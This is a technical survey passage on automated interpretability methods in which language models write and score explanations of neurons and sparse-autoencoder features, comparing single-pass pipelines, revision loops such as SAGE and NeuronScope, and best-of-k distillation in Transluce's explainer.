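When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on 480 random neurons with GPT-4 as the explainer, the average score was 0.12. The new explanations averaged 0.23 on neurons whose published explanations had scored above 0.35. Part of this drop probably comes from the simulator, since they had to use the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Another part is probably selection: scores are noisy, so some neurons pass the threshold by luck and score lower when tested again. Five authors, who didn't know which prompt had produced which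 explanation, compared explanations of neurons from this higher-scoring group with the neurons' displayed activations and rated them 4.4 out of 5 on average. An explanation can therefore look right beside a neuron's top excerpts and still predict its activations badly.

These figures are dated, since both GPT-2 and the GPT-4 of 2023 are far behind current models, but the design has lasted much longer. Paulo and colleagues use the same sequence for SAE features. They collect activations, have a language model explain selected contexts, and score the explanations on other contexts.

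A fixed pipeline can do well when the unit is simple. Atkinson and Feucht describe Summarize and Score, a method from a team led by Chandan Singh and Aliyah Hsu. A language model summarises the phrases that activate a unit most, then writes new texts to test the summary. On artificial units with known descriptions, the method recovered the right description 88% of the time, and about 67% with a restricted set of texts or a lot of noise. The researchers drew the texts from the dataset they had used to define the units, which probably helped.

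### How Neuronpedia labels features

Explainers are often trained on Neuronpedia's labels. According to Neuronpedia's page *oai_token-act-pair*, one type of label is made with OpenAI's method, using the default prompts and the same format of tokens and activations. Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, modified the code to support newer models and longer prompts. The models that write these labels include GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

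Explainer models sometimes give conflicting labels to the same feature. For feature 3553 of an SAE on layer 6 of Gemma-2B, GPT-4o mini's label was discussions of economic agreements or negotiations. GPT-4o's was "names of places or locations", and GPT-4 Turbo's was a longer version of the same idea. The excerpt displayed with all three labels is a fragment of a citation to the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, which fits none of them well. For another feature of the same SAE, the labels from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both describe mentions of small and medium-sized businesses.

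The fixed pipeline has no step that resolves such a disagreement. Scoring could show which label predicts better, but it happens after the explainer has finished. An explainer fine-tuned on the GPT-4o mini label would learn the economic reading whether or not it is correct.

### What the score changes

The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" come from control engineering. A heater on a timer is open loop because it runs on schedule however warm the room is. A heater with a thermostat is closed loop because the measured temperature changes what the heater does next. Adding a thermometer to the heater on a timer doesn't close the loop, because the reading doesn't affect the heater.

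An explanation procedure is open loop if its scores change neither the text of an explanation nor the explainer, and closed loop if they change either. If deleting every score would have left every explanation the same, word for word, the loop is open.

| What the score changes | Example | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Storing each explanation with its score | Open |
| The choice among finished explanations | Best-of-k | Open |
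| The text of one explanation | Revising it after a failed test | Closed, for one feature |
| The explainer's weights | Preference training or reinforcement learning | Closed, for all later features |

Best-of-k means sampling k explanations and keeping the one with the highest score. Without the scores, the explainer would have written the same k candidates, and only the choice among them would be lost. This makes it open loop, and Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, also say that best-of-k lacks a feedback loop. There is a case for the opposite view, because the explanation that a reader finally sees does depend on the score. But selection can return only what the explainer would have written anyway. If each attempt has a probability $q$ of producing the correct explanation, the chance of at least one correct candidate is

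$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With ten candidates, the chance that at least one is right is 40% when $q = 0.05$ but only 5% when $q = 0.005$. Selection is therefore least useful for features that the explainer almost never gets right. Those features would benefit most from a different attempt informed by the errors of the last one.

Filtering a training set by score is harder to classify, but it is a closed loop by the deletion test. In a preliminary experiment for *Activation Oracles* (2025), which describes a model trained to answer questions about activations, the researchers generated explanations for the first 20,000 features of each SAE. They kept the features with detection scores above 80%, about 15,000 per layer and 45,000 in total, and trained on those explanations. Without the scores, they would have trained on about 60,000 explanations and ended up with different weights, so the model might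 have explained later features differently.

It is a weak one, however, because the scores rate explanations from an existing pipeline, and the model in training gets no feedback on its own attempts. The threshold also compares features with one another, so a feature with a poor explanation drops out of the training set and the model never sees a better explanation of it. The trained model became much better at describing SAE features but didn't surpass the GPT-5 mini baseline, and the researchers left this data out of their final training mixture.

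Distillation of selected explanations is closed loop for the same reason, and the feedback is stronger if the explainer wrote the candidates itself. Choi and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned an explainer on high-scoring candidates. Let $\pi_\theta(e \mid x)$ be the probability that an explainer with weights $\theta$ writes explanation $e$ for feature $x$, and let $r(e)$ be 1 if $e$ passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. A standard identity gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the pass rate:

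$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}[r(e)] = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(e)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is, up to a constant, the average update from fine-tuning on the explanations that passed. The first step of fine-tuning on an explainer's own filtered output is therefore a step of reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. The equivalence fails if another model wrote the explanations. It also weakens as the weights move away from those that produced the explanations, unless the updated explainer writes new explanations and someone scores them.

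He and colleagues draw the distinction differently. They call existing methods open loop because these use feedback "merely for scoring or filtering", when it could be a learning signal for the explainer. The label is reasonable for methods that score explanations or filter finished ones before publication. It is debatable for methods that filter training data, since the choice of examples affects what the explainer learns. He and colleagues also build their own preference pairs by ranking finished candidates by score. Their method gives stronger feedback because it keeps a losing explanation as well as the winner, and because the trained explainer then writes a new set of candidates.

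Researchers can also use scores to choose the explainer's prompt. Lee and colleagues compared five prompts this way. Their Summary prompt, which shows the plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens, cut the prompt to 959 tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, but with GPT-4 no prompt was significantly better overall. Adopting the better prompt changes every later explanation, so this is also a closed loop, although researchers apply the feedback manually.

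OpenAI used the score to change the thing being explained. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team started from a random direction in the activation space of layer 10 and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. The team then held the simulated activations fixed, moved the direction to correlate better with them, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This loop can find directions that are easy to describe, but it doesn't improve the explanation of a neuron or SAE feature that someone has already chosen.

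### Revising an explanation with counterexamples

OpenAI also tried a loop in which GPT-4 suggests possible counterexamples to its own explanation, the target model processes them, and GPT-4 revises the explanation based on the activations. For example, if GPT-4 has explained the "don't stop" feature as "the word 'stop'", it might suggest "The bus stop" and "Please stop". Neither activates the feature, so GPT-4 can add the missing condition.

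These counterexamples are hard negatives. OpenAI reports that revision increased scores. Lee and colleagues note that the published explanations include additional refining steps, so the public dataset was not produced by the fixed pipeline alone.

Revision depends on GPT-4 thinking of the right test. If all of the top excerpts contain "don't stop", GPT-4 may settle on the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" and never test "won't stop". It can correct an explanation that is too broad by finding texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature. To discover that an explanation is too narrow, it has to test texts that the explanation excludes, and there are far more of those to choose from.

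MAIA, a related system for image models that Atkinson and Feucht describe, can run a wider range of tests. In it, GPT-4V can retrieve the images that activate a unit most, generate new images and edit existing ones, and it uses each result to plan the next experiment. On artificial neurons with known descriptions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of an earlier single-step method, and slightly preferred them to explanations written by people with the same tools.

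### SAGE

*SAGE* (Han, Xu et al., 2025) uses a much more elaborate loop for SAE features. The same model, GPT-5, proposes explanations, designs tests, analyses the activations and reviews the evidence.

The process starts with the ten texts that activate the feature most, taken from Neuronpedia. From these GPT-5 writes several hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. The experimental set-up specifies four hypotheses, although the paper elsewhere gives ten as the default. For each one, GPT-5 writes a test text, and the target model and SAE return the feature's actual activation on it. There are four possible outcomes:

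- Accept: the text activates the feature strongly, as predicted, and the hypothesis stands.
- Reject: repeated tests contradict the hypothesis, so GPT-5 drops it.
- Refine: the hypothesis is partly right, so GPT-5 rewrites it and designs another test.
- Refute: the result contradicts the prediction, but GPT-5 keeps the hypothesis for now and tries a different text to find out why.

Despite the name, a "refuted" hypothesis is kept for another test. The loop continues until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or reached the maximum number of turns. GPT-5 then reviews the evidence, requests up to three rounds of further tests if necessary, and combines the accepted hypotheses into one explanation. It can keep two hypotheses for a feature that responds to two unrelated things.

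Neuronpedia labelled one Qwen3-4B feature as negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE's tests with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, and its final explanation covers only "can't". Neuronpedia described another feature, in Gemma-2-2B, as responding to thread synchronisation, the mechanisms that stop parts of a program from interfering with one another. Tests confirmed that the feature responds to locks in Python, C++ and Java code, but not to a sentence about the lock on a door.

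Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's single-pass method, using GPT-5 and the same top texts for both. They tested ten features from each of four layers in three models. The table shows their results averaged over the four layers. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on held-out texts with high, medium and low activations.

| Target model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
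|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and layer, from an average of 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy rose in 11 and stayed the same in one, with the average rising from 0.64 to 0.71. With only ten features per layer, the gain in any one layer is uncertain. The largest, from 0.12 to 0.67 in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, might be quite different with another ten features. But the overall improvement is unlikely to be chance, because the results were consistent across the 12 comparisons.

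The larger rise in generative accuracy is harder to interpret, because SAGE accepts a hypothesis when text written from it activates the feature, which is almost exactly what generative accuracy measures. An explanation that has passed such tests should do well on more of them. Generative accuracy also rewards narrow explanations, so the loop could raise it by producing explanations that omit part of what a feature responds to. Predictive accuracy penalises such omissions on held-out activating texts, so its smaller rise is better evidence that the explanations became more accurate overall.

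Some of the explanations also look like records of the tests. One lists "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" as activating words, and excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster". If the feature responds to a few unrelated words, a list is the correct explanation. But the list could equally mean that the explainer collected test results without finding the pattern behind them. Testing the feature on words from neither list would help to distinguish these two cases.

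He et al. use SAGE's generative accuracy metric but describe current explanation methods as open loop. That is accurate if "loop" means one that trains the explainer, but SAGE does use feedback when explaining a single feature, repeatedly revising the explanation in response to activations.

### Falsifying explanations with similar sentences

SAGE relies on GPT-5 to invent informative tests. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) instead uses similarity to find close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the "don't stop" feature, "Please stop" would be a much closer negative than a sentence about interest rates.

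Choosing negatives by similarity has an advantage over asking the explainer for counterexamples because it doesn't rely on the explainer to identify its own possible mistakes. However, it does depend on how similarity is measured. A measure based on meaning might rank "The bus stop" as a distant negative for "Don't stop now" because their meanings differ, even though both contain the word "stop".

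Ma and colleagues also build each explanation from separate components, which suits a feature that responds to several things. A single sentence has to join those things with "or" or replace them with a vague general term. Their explainer refines explanations through a tree-based search, in which one explanation can have several revisions and each revision can be revised further, so a bad revision needn't end the search.

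They report that the component format and the tree-based explainer both improve explanation quality, and that tests with close negatives expose biases in existing methods. Close negatives can therefore be used both to revise an explanation and to evaluate it. Each use should have its own set of sentences, because an explainer will do well on sentences it has already revised its explanation to exclude.

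### Revising from a history of scores

NeuronScope, Liu and colleagues' method for explaining polysemantic neurons, gives the explainer a different kind of feedback. GPT-4o first drafts broad explanations from the top texts and splits them into single conditions. A clustering algorithm then groups similar conditions, and each group supplies one starting explanation. Neurons averaged about five groups in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

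GPT-4o then revises each group's explanation for up to five rounds. In each round, it receives the earlier explanations, ranked by simulation score, and writes eight new candidates based on the best one. A fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct acts as the simulator, and the highest-scoring candidate goes into the next round.

This feedback contains much less information than SAGE's. The revision prompt gives GPT-4o a score for each explanation but not the texts on which the explanation failed. From a score of 0.67 for "the word 'stop'", GPT-4o can tell that something is wrong but not that "The bus stop" caused the error. It has to infer the problem from how earlier changes in wording affected the score.

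Scores still rose in all 12 layers tested, by 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the average rose from 0.453 to 0.508. Liu and colleagues report that, for a sample of 20 Llama neurons, improvement became marginal by about the fifth round.

The comparison doesn't show that the feedback caused the gain, because the baseline uses one unselected explanation per group, whereas the full method scores up to 40 and keeps the best. Selection alone would raise the score. For normally distributed scores, the best of 40 independent candidates is expected to be 2.16 standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation among candidates for one neuron were 0.04, selection would add about 0.09 without any revision. The same score was also used both to choose the winners and to measure the result. A fair control would sample 40 explanations without showing GPT-4o any scores,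 pick the best, and test both methods on new texts.

Revision doesn't always make an explanation narrower. One neuron's ordinary description lists American towns such as Corvallis, Rolla and Pullman, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope's version has three parts: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and the names of any populated places worldwide. The third part includes the second, so the second part's restriction has no effect. NeuronScope revises each part separately, so nothing prevents one part from becoming broad enough to cover another.

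### Cost per feature

Single-pass pipelines cost very little per feature. EleutherAI estimated the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $8,500, or about 0.6 cents each.

SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn with five or ten initial hypotheses, and 31,500 with 15. Predictive accuracy rose from 0.648 with five hypotheses to 0.664 with ten, but only to 0.667 with 15. Han and colleagues give no price, so this comparison uses the Claude 3.5 Sonnet prices behind Paulo and colleagues' estimates. At about $3.20 per million tokens, mostly input, one turn would cost around 8.5 cents. Five turns would cost about 42 cents per feature, roughly 75 times as much as EleutherAI's single pass. The same 1.5 million features would cost about $640,000 instead of $8,500. Model prices have fallen a long way since 2024, but a general fall doesn't change the ratio.

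NeuronScope is computationally demanding mainly because it scores so many candidate explanations. With five groups per neuron, five rounds and eight candidates per round, a Llama neuron can require 200 simulations. At that rate, explaining all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would require about 92 million. Liu and colleagues list this overhead as a limitation that may rule out exhaustive analysis.

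The cost of a loop is less of a problem for someone who wants to understand only a few features. A researcher who suspects that 20 features are involved in a behaviour can easily spend a dollar on each. A loop is also useful when a wrong explanation would have serious consequences, because it leaves a record of which texts the researcher can and can't expect to activate the feature.

### The next feature starts from nothing

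OpenAI's revisions, SAGE and NeuronScope all leave the explainer's weights unchanged. Suppose SAGE's tests show that a feature labelled "n't" responds only to "can't". The next feature might respond only to "won't", but GPT-5 will start with the same tendency to describe contractions too broadly, and more tests will be needed to correct it. SAGE keeps a separate history of hypotheses, texts and activations for each feature.

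A researcher can carry over some lessons by hand, for instance by adding an instruction to test each contraction separately. This works for mistakes that people notice and can write a rule to prevent. It is less practical for thousands of small regularities, such as which kinds of top excerpts tend to make a trigger look broader than it is.

Training stores such regularities in the weights. For models with eight or nine billion parameters, He and colleagues needed about an hour on one A100 for supervised fine-tuning and another hour for each of two rounds of preference training. Building the preference data took three to four hours per round, so the total was around nine to eleven hours. The trained explainer then explains each new feature in a single pass, without testing the explanation on the target model. The computing time spent on feedback is spread over every feature it describes later.

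A trained explainer that works in a single pass cannot correct an unusual mistake, whereas testing in a revision loop can show that the explanation of a particular feature is wrong. The two approaches can be combined by having a trained explainer write the first drafts and using a loop to test those for the most important features. The loops also produce suitable training data, because each broad explanation that failed a test can be matched with the revision that passed to form a preference pair.

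## Training on the best of many candidates

Researchers trained explainers on human-written descriptions before they trained them on a score. The best-known example is MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced for image models.

### MILAN and the limits of human labels

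MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with a mask on each image marking the regions where the neuron is active. Hernandez and colleagues showed paid workers these image sets for about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models. For each set, three workers each summarised the marked regions in one sentence.

A captioning model learned from these 60,000 sentences to estimate $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe image set $E$ with description $d$. A second model learned $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use that description for any neuron at all. To label a new neuron, MILAN generates 50 candidates with the captioning model and returns the one with the highest value of

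$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

The second term lowers the score of stock phrases that people use for many neurons. MILAN already chose the best of 50 candidates. But its score measures how people write about images and does not test whether a description predicts the neuron's activations.

MILAN's labels helped improve an image classifier that relied too much on text printed in the pictures. Deleting 13 neurons that MILAN had linked to text raised its accuracy on misleading images by 4.9 percentage points.

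Each label took about 30 seconds and cost eight cents, so the whole set took about 500 hours and $4,800. Researchers could afford that once, but a new kind of target model may need a new set of labels. MILAN did badly on concepts missing from its training data, and described a neuron for sea life as "similar color patterns". *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such descriptions, says that the need for a curated dataset limits MILAN in other settings. Text neurons also take longer to label. Choi and colleagues' expert needed an average of 3.6 minutes for each.

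People also disagree about what they see. For one neuron, the three workers described whiskers and flowers, many thin lines in a row, and lines radiating from a centre. All three may be fair summaries of the same 15 images, but they predict different activations on other images, and human labels alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

Describe-and-Dissect, a later method for vision models introduced in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, uses existing general-purpose models and needs no labelled data or training.

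### Transluce's neuron explainer

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues replaced human labels with the highest-scoring of many machine-written descriptions. Their target model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took texts from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million chatbot conversations. They divided the texts into three equal parts: one for writing descriptions, one for choosing between them, and one for final tests.

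For each neuron, Transluce collected the texts with the most positive activations and those with the most negative, and described each set separately. Finding these texts for every neuron took about 64 hours on two A100 GPUs, according to *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the guide to Transluce's code.

The explainer receives 10 to 20 of the texts, with double curly brackets around the tokens that activate the neuron strongly. A text about deadlines might appear as "{{Submissions}} are {{due}} September 1st". This format leaves the sentence intact, unlike OpenAI's list of tokens and activations, but it doesn't show which of the marked tokens activate the neuron more strongly than others.

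The explainer then writes $k$ descriptions, each from a slightly different prompt. The prompts vary in the number and choice of texts and in the single worked example, which comes from a pool of 19 neuron puzzles with known answers. This variation makes the candidates less alike. Choosing the best of 50 near-copies of one description would help little.

Each candidate gets a simulation score on 25 texts from the second part of the data. Twenty are the neuron's most activating texts in that part. The other five are random texts meant to penalise broad descriptions, though they will rarely include a hard negative.

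### Five descriptions of one neuron

Neuron 8,883 in layer 31 shows how much the choice between candidates can matter. Its top texts include a legal notice in capitals, a software bug report, and passages in Russian and Italian. Their subjects are unrelated, but several contain the letters "ab" or the Cyrillic equivalent, as in "NOTABUG" and the Italian "stabilito". The table gives five of the explainer's candidates, mostly shortened.

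| Candidate description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Marked terms, especially technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |

The same model wrote all five explanations from texts that activate the same neuron. Four describe the apparent subject or look of the texts, and one identifies the spelling. Picking one of the five at random gives an average score of 0.25. Picking the better of two random candidates raises this to 0.45, and the best of three to 0.61. Nearly all the gain comes from the last candidate, since without it the best score would be 0.28.

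Even the winning candidate doesn't state a clear rule. It lists "Aty" and "EB", which don't contain "ab", and a reader can't tell from it whether the neuron would respond to "cabbage". The score shows that the list predicts activations well on 25 texts, most of which were chosen because they activate the neuron strongly.

### Training the simulator in two stages

Scoring 50 candidates per description is practical only if the simulator uses little compute. The method Choi and colleagues took from OpenAI requires a long prompt, and it needs a large model because the model has to do the task from instructions alone. They instead fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to do the task from a short prompt with no worked examples.

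A simulator should learn from accurate descriptions paired with real activations, but identifying accurate descriptions requires either a person or a simulator that already works. Choi and colleagues dealt with this circularity by training twice.

The first simulator was trained on about 105,000 texts, with 25 for each sign of activation for each of 2,109 neurons. Each text was paired with a random candidate description of its neuron, so many of the descriptions must have been poor. If the description is "mentions of stability" and the neuron is active on "NOTABUG", training rewards the simulator for predicting a high activation that doesn't follow from the description. Over many such examples, a simulator can learn to give descriptions too little weight and to rely on which tokens tend to activate neurons in general.

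This first simulator only had to be good enough to rank candidate descriptions. Choi and colleagues used it to find the best description for each of 2,000 new neurons, then trained a second simulator on those descriptions, using about 21,000 examples. The second simulator therefore learned from descriptions more like the accurate ones it would later have to recognise. They give this as their reason for the second stage, but don't compare the two simulators' accuracy.

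The procedure could also pass on errors. If the first simulator gives unjustifiably high scores to a style of wording, that style will be common among the selected candidates, and the second simulator will learn from it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that fine-tuning may teach the simulator links between descriptions and activations that people can't interpret.

Chat models use special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of a text, and some neurons respond to them. Because the simulator shared a vocabulary with the target model, it couldn't at first score descriptions that mentioned these tokens, so Choi and colleagues added four new tokens to stand for them. Their code still requires the target model and the simulator to split text into tokens in the same way, so many other target models would need their own simulators.

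The design also works for SAE features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) trained a simulator in the same way on Neuronpedia labels. Transluce has released the simulator's weights.

### How the score grows with the number of candidates

More candidates give a better winner, but each one adds less than the last. Choi and colleagues measured the average score of the best of $k$ descriptions for 2,000 neurons, using GPT-4o mini without fine-tuning. The curve follows a power law with a ceiling, which has the general form

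$$s(k) \approx s_\infty - a\,k^{-b}.$$

Here $s_\infty$ is the score that the curve approaches as $k$ grows, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Each doubling of $k$ multiplies the gap between the score and $s_\infty$ by the same factor, $2^{-b}$. If $b$ were 0.5, for example, halving the gap would take four times as many candidates. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50, so researchers can estimate the benefit of more sampling beforehand.

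A simple model shows how such a curve can arise. If each candidate for a neuron is good with probability $q$, the chance that all $k$ are bad is $(1-q)^k$, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. But neurons differ in difficulty. If $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure is

$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^k\,dq = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which for large $k$ is a power law with $b = 1$. Easy neurons get a good description within a few attempts, and later gains come from harder and harder ones. Real scores are graded, so this explains only the shape of the curve. The ceiling would include neurons that no candidate describes well, and those that no short text could describe.

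### Distilling the winners

Sampling dozens of candidate explanations for each new neuron is wasteful if a model can learn to write the best one directly. Choi and colleagues trained two explainers to do this, one after the other.

Transluce first had GPT-4o mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each sign of 2,000 random neurons, about 200,000 in all. For each set of texts, the researchers kept the highest-scoring candidate and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to produce it from 10 to 20 of the neuron's top texts. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 candidates for each sign of all 458,752 neurons, and Transluce published the highest-scoring ones as a database. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database descriptions of 8,000 neurons.

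On neurons outside the training data, the best of 50 candidate explanations from the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini scored as high as the best of about 150 from the original model would. The original model's fitted curve also leveled off at a lower score, so it would remain behind even with unlimited sampling. The much smaller Llama explainer, trained on data written by the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, scored slightly higher than that model.

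A student can outperform its teacher because it learns from the best of the teacher's 25 attempts instead of a typical one. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of such distillation makes a model only as good as best-of-k sampling from the original, and that improving further takes another round. Choi and colleagues' chain has two rounds, although the second trains a different model.

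The actual gain is far below this limit. If the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini had fully learned to write the best of 50, each of its descriptions would be as good as the original model's best of 50, and its own best of 50 would match the original's best of 2,500. It is estimated to match only the original's best of 150. One likely reason is that the explainer can't predict from a neuron's top texts which candidate will win, because that also depends on 25 other texts it isn't given and partly on luck. It can learn general traits of winning descriptions, such as that they tend to name exact word fragments more often than vague topics, but it still has to find the right fragments for each neuron.

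Labelling every neuron cost $15,951 for GPT-4o mini and $5,174 for simulation, or about $0.046 per neuron. That covered 50 candidates per neuron, 25 for each sign, so each candidate cost less than a tenth of a cent to write and score. Simulation made up only a quarter of the total because the simulator was small. The Llama explainer would have avoided the GPT-4o mini charges, but Choi and colleagues didn't have enough GPUs to run it on every neuron as quickly.

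### Which prompts produce better winners

Choi and colleagues also tested their choice of prompt, using GPT-4o mini without fine-tuning. Marking active tokens with brackets gave higher scores than listing every token with its activation. Because the simulator had been trained on descriptions written with brackets, they repeated the test on 100 neurons using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator, with prompting alone, and brackets again gave higher scores.

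One worked example in the prompt gave better results than several, and asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering lowered the scores. Choi and colleagues suspect that extra examples and explicit reasoning both make the candidates more alike, so the best one is less likely to be much better than the rest. This can't fully explain the effect of extra examples, because they also lowered the score when the explainer wrote only one description.

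These results apply to a small model from 2024, and a current explainer may well benefit from reasoning. The interaction with selection is more general, because best-of-k uses only the top candidate. A prompt that raises the candidates' average quality but makes them more alike can still make the best one worse.

### Comparison with a human expert

Four experts first described several neurons, and the one whose descriptions scored most consistently well then described 100. This expert, a co-author of the paper, saw the same kind of texts as the explainer and could revise each description after seeing its simulation score. The expert wrote an average of three versions per neuron, while the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini wrote 25. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues used the second part of the data to choose the expert's best description and the model's best, then compared the two on the third part.

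| Simulator | Machine descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons on which the machine scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The fine-tuned simulator was trained on descriptions from a similar explainer, which could bias its scores towards the machine's descriptions. The prompted simulator had no such training, and the difference with it is smaller but still statistically significant (p = 0.02), so familiarity with the machine's style probably doesn't explain the whole result.

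The difference in the number of attempts is harder to discount. The explainer had 25 and the expert about three, and the power law implies that part of the explainer's lead comes from the extra attempts. The comparison supports the claim that the whole procedure can match or exceed an expert on this score at a tiny fraction of the cost, but not that a single description from the explainer is better than one from the expert.

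Choosing the best candidate explanations by their scores on one set of texts inflated those scores only slightly. On 100 neurons, the chosen explanations' scores on those texts differed from their scores on new texts by an average of 0.04.

### Explanations that the explainer never samples

Selection found a good description of neuron 8,883 only because one candidate picked up on spelling. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) works out how many samples are enough in general. Let $\pi$ be an ideal explainer and $\hat\pi$ the one that writes the candidates. $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is the probability that an explanation drawn from $\pi$ is at least $M$ times as likely under $\pi$ as under $\hat\pi$. For scores between 0 and 1, if $\mathrm{Cov}_M \le 1/2$ and the number of candidates satisfies

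$$N \ge 2M \ln(1/\varepsilon),$$

then the winner's expected score falls short of the ideal explainer's by at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$.

Suppose the real explainer is more than a tenth as likely as the ideal one to write each explanation that the ideal one might write. Then $M = 10$ gives $\mathrm{Cov}_M = 0$, and 60 candidates keep the shortfall below 0.05. If the real explainer is only a little more than a hundredth as likely to write them, the same guarantee takes 600 candidates.

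Fine-tuning on the best candidates has a similar limit. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), Huang, Block and colleagues prove that it works when the original model already gives good answers enough probability, and that reinforcement learning can work without this condition if it deliberately explores unusual answers. Their proofs concern a model that scores its own answers by the probability it assigns them, so they apply only by analogy to an explainer scored on activations.

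Distillation can still make rare descriptions more common. If descriptions of word fragments are the best candidates for a few hundred neurons, the fine-tuned explainer will generate them more often for other neurons. But the training data contains no examples of a kind of description that is never the best candidate in the first round.

### What the losing candidates could have taught

Fine-tuning on the winners discards 49 of every 50 candidates. For neuron 8,883, it makes the explainer more likely to produce the list of word fragments but gives no direct signal that "technical information" was a poor answer, which preference training would provide. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) identifies this as a general weakness of fine-tuning on winners, because a model can keep repeating an error that nothing explicitly penalises.

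Training on the best candidate also discards its score, so a description that scored 0.86 counts the same as one that scored 0.20 if each was the best for its neuron. Choi and colleagues describe no minimum score, so for difficult neurons the explainer may have learned to imitate bad descriptions because they were the best of 50 candidates.

Results from mathematics suggest that training only on the best candidates can produce most of the improvement gained by methods that also use the others. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math on mathematics problems. Training on correct answers alone raised its average accuracy on three tests from 23.6% to 52.3%. A refined version of this method reached 56.1%, compared with 56.3% for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also uses the incorrect answers.

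Training on correct answers alone was faster at first, but the model's answers soon became less varied and GRPO overtook this method. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that positive examples quickly reduce variety, negative examples preserve it, and training on either kind alone eventually harms reasoning.

Loss of variety would be a particular problem for Choi and colleagues' method, which samples 25 candidates from the fine-tuned explainer and relies on differences between them. The explainer's higher maximum score suggests that one round of training didn't cause serious harm. More rounds against the same simulator would be riskier, because each would favour whatever wording scores well with that simulator.

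### Activations below the very top

The explainer writes candidate descriptions from the texts that most activate a neuron, and 20 of the 25 texts used to choose the best candidate are also top-activating texts. The example command provided with Transluce's code searches a million texts and stores the top 100 per neuron, or 0.01%. A description that fits only these extreme cases can be chosen, and fine-tuning then trains the explainer to write more like it.

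Choi and colleagues met this problem when they used the descriptions to investigate the model's behaviour. Neurons that mattered to an answer were often less active than in their top texts, so their descriptions might not fit the text under investigation. Some neurons described as biblical were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Users who wanted to change the model's behaviour by adjusting neurons also needed to know in which related contexts a neuron is inactive, but a score based mostly on top texts hardly tests this.

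One remedy is to draw texts from a wider range. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method that samples from the top 1% of activations, sorts the texts into five groups by similarity and writes a separate description for each group. These descriptions can cover a neuron's secondary meanings, which a single winning description can leave out. The method still excludes the other 99% of activations, including moderate ones that may affect the model's answer.

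## Training an explainer to read a feature's vector

An explainer that reads example texts can describe only what those texts contain, and finding them requires running the target model over a large corpus. Vector injection uses an SAE feature's decoder direction instead of example texts. This direction has as many dimensions as the target model's residual stream, so researchers can insert it into a language model's activations and ask the model what it means. The explainer is usually a copy of the target model, because the direction has a meaning only in the space where the SAE learned it.

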